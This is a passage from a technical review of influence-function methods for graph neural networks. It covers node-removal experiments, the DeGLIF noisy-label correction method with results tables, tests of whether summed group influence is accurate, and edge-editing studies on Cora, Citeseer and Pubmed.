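On Cora, removing the top 15% of training nodes by influence (21 nodes) lowered accuracy by 23 points, compared with 2 points for removing the nodes with the most links. The effect was much weaker on Pubmed, where 15% is only nine nodes. On Citeseer, removing the top 5% by influence was no more damaging than removing the top 5% by number of links, which left accuracy at 69.4%.

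The scores clearly contain useful information, but this test does not require much precision. Neither the order within the removed group nor the size of any score affects the final accuracy. Scores that simply favour one class may even be enough. Cora has 20 training labels per class, so 21 removals could eliminate a whole class from the training set. Its largest class contains 818 of the 2,708 papers, and a model that could no longer recognise it would lose up to 30 points of accuracy. Random removal and removal by links usually spread the damage over several classes. A harder baseline would remove all 20 training nodes from the largest class.

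Scores computed on SGC can be used to damage a GCN, and Antonelli and Bojchevski found a similar result with weighted Banzhaf values. Removing nodes by values computed on SGC lowered the accuracy of a GCN and a GAT almost as much as removing them by each model's own values. A simpler model with exact influence scores may therefore be better for choosing groups of nodes than a direct but less stable calculation on the GCN.

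### Correcting noisy labels

Kumar and Hemachandra use influence scores to repair labels in a method called DeGLIF. It starts with a graph whose training labels may be wrong and a small set of nodes, usually 50, whose labels are known to be right. It then works as follows:

1. Train a GCN on the noisy labels.
2. Estimate how deleting each training node would change the loss on each of the 50 clean nodes.
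3. Mark a training node as mislabelled if its deletion should lower that loss enough.
4. Give each marked node the most probable other class according to the first GCN, and train a second GCN on the corrected labels.

The third step has two versions. One takes a vote, counting the clean nodes whose loss should fall and ignoring the size of each change. The other adds up the estimated changes and compares the total with a threshold. On Cora, the final test accuracies in per cent were:

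| Noise | Wrong labels | Ordinary GCN | Vote by sign | Summed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 10% | 84.5 | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| Symmetric | 30% | 76.5 | 82.1 | 84.3 |
| Symmetric | 50% | 59.1 | 76.8 | 80.5 |
| Pairwise | 10% | 85.2 | 86.0 | 85.9 |
| Pairwise | 30% | 72.7 | 76.7 | 78.5 |
| Pairwise | 50% | 43.7 | 48.6 | 51.8 |

With symmetric noise, a wrong label is equally likely to be any other class. With pairwise noise, it is always the next class in a fixed list, so the errors are systematic and harder to correct.

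Comparing the two versions gives some idea of how accurate the scores need to be. The signs alone provide most of the gain under symmetric noise, and the sizes add several points when many labels are wrong. The scores' absolute scale matters much less, because the researchers choose the threshold from five values by validation accuracy. If every score were half its correct size, a threshold half as large would mark the same nodes.

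The relabelling step also limits accuracy, because it can replace one wrong label with another even when the influence scores have correctly identified a mislabelled node. Under symmetric noise, the method restored the true class for 79% of the mislabelled nodes it correctly identified when 10% of labels were wrong, and for 58% when half were wrong.

Label-removal scores would suit this purpose better than node-deletion scores. Kumar and Hemachandra themselves derive the estimated effect of changing a label, and all the terms for neighbours cancel:

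$$\hat\theta_{\text{relabelled}} - \hat\theta \approx \frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\big(\nabla\ell(z_i,y_i) - \nabla\ell(z_i,y_i')\big),$$

where $y_i'$ is the new label. Comparing label-removal scores with deletion scores would show whether the neighbour terms help to find wrong labels or get in the way.

The version with summed scores had the best average rank in tests that included 11 other methods or baselines. Part of this advantage may come from the clean labels. On a version of Cora with two classes and 35% wrong labels, accuracy rose from 74.9% with 10 clean nodes to 78.5% with 50 and 82.4% with 200. The choice of training nodes mattered too. On the data split preferred for TSS, a competing method that begins with nodes far from class boundaries, TSS reached 80.2% and DeGLIF 79.6% on Cora with half the labels wrong at random. DeGLIF still led by six points for pairwise noise at the same level.

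The gains were also smaller on ogbn-arxiv, a large graph. With 400 clean nodes and half the labels wrong, DeGLIF raised accuracy from 64.1% to 65.1% for symmetric noise and from 31.6% to 36.7% for pairwise noise.

### Adding up influence scores for a group

DeGLIF's theory assumes that the influence of a group is the sum of its members' scores, although the example with two duplicates shows that this can fail badly. Kumar and Hemachandra therefore checked the assumption. For each group size, they drew 100 random sets of training nodes, added up the scores in each set, and retrained the GCN from scratch without those nodes. The Pearson correlations between estimated and actual changes in validation loss were:

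| Nodes removed | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.77 |
| 25 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.77 |
| 200 | 0.76 |

Every set in a comparison has the same number of nodes, so these correlations cannot arise just because larger sets have larger effects. The scores are therefore informative about random groups of up to 200 nodes. But interactions between nodes could make every estimate too small without lowering the correlation.

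Random groups are also an easier case than the groups people usually want to remove. A random set of 25 papers from a training set of more than a thousand will contain few near-duplicates and only a small share of any class, whereas the 25 papers that most strongly support one prediction are likely to come from the same class and may cite one another. Testing sets chosen by their scores would show whether adding scores works for these groups.

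BIND, the method in *Interpreting Unfairness in Graph Neural Networks via Training Node Attribution*, does use selected sets, but their varying sizes make its high correlations hard to interpret. Making a model fairer by deleting nodes requires a set whose removal reduces the difference between the model's predictions for two groups of people. It matters little whether the scores divide the credit correctly among the nodes in that set. Blaming a particular node for the unfairness requires much more accurate scores.

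#### Many edges at once

Heo and colleagues tested groups of edges instead of nodes. They inserted 10, 20 or 100 edges at once into Cora and compared the estimated and actual changes in validation loss for a four-layer GCN. The estimates became less accurate as the number of edges grew, though the correlation was still 0.84 for 100 insertions. They attribute this to larger shifts in the weights, which a linear estimate approximates less well.

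This test is less demanding than Kumar and Hemachandra's in one respect, because the actual change again came from fine-tuning with the PBRF objective instead of retraining from scratch. The figure also does not reliably predict the effect of deleting a node with 100 links, since edges that meet at one node are likely to interact more than edges spread across the graph.

The same study also shows that accurate influence scores do not always help improve a model. The researchers edited the edges that should most improve validation loss, over-squashing or Dirichlet energy, then trained and tested the GCN on the edited graph. Edits chosen for validation loss raised test accuracy on Cora from 81.0% to 82.1%, with smaller gains on Citeseer and Pubmed. Edits chosen for the other two measures brought no consistent gain, although the estimates for those measures correlated more strongly with actual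 changes.

Rough scores can help find damaging edits. When Chen and colleagues used SGC scores to choose 5% of Cora's edges to remove, a GCN's accuracy fell from 81.1% to 72.8%. Heo and colleagues applied the earlier graph formula directly to a GCN, and an attack on 5% of the edges lowered accuracy only from 81.0% to 80.6%. The experiments differ in other ways, but the choice of model probably explains much of the gap, since the formula's estimates are far more accurate for SGC.
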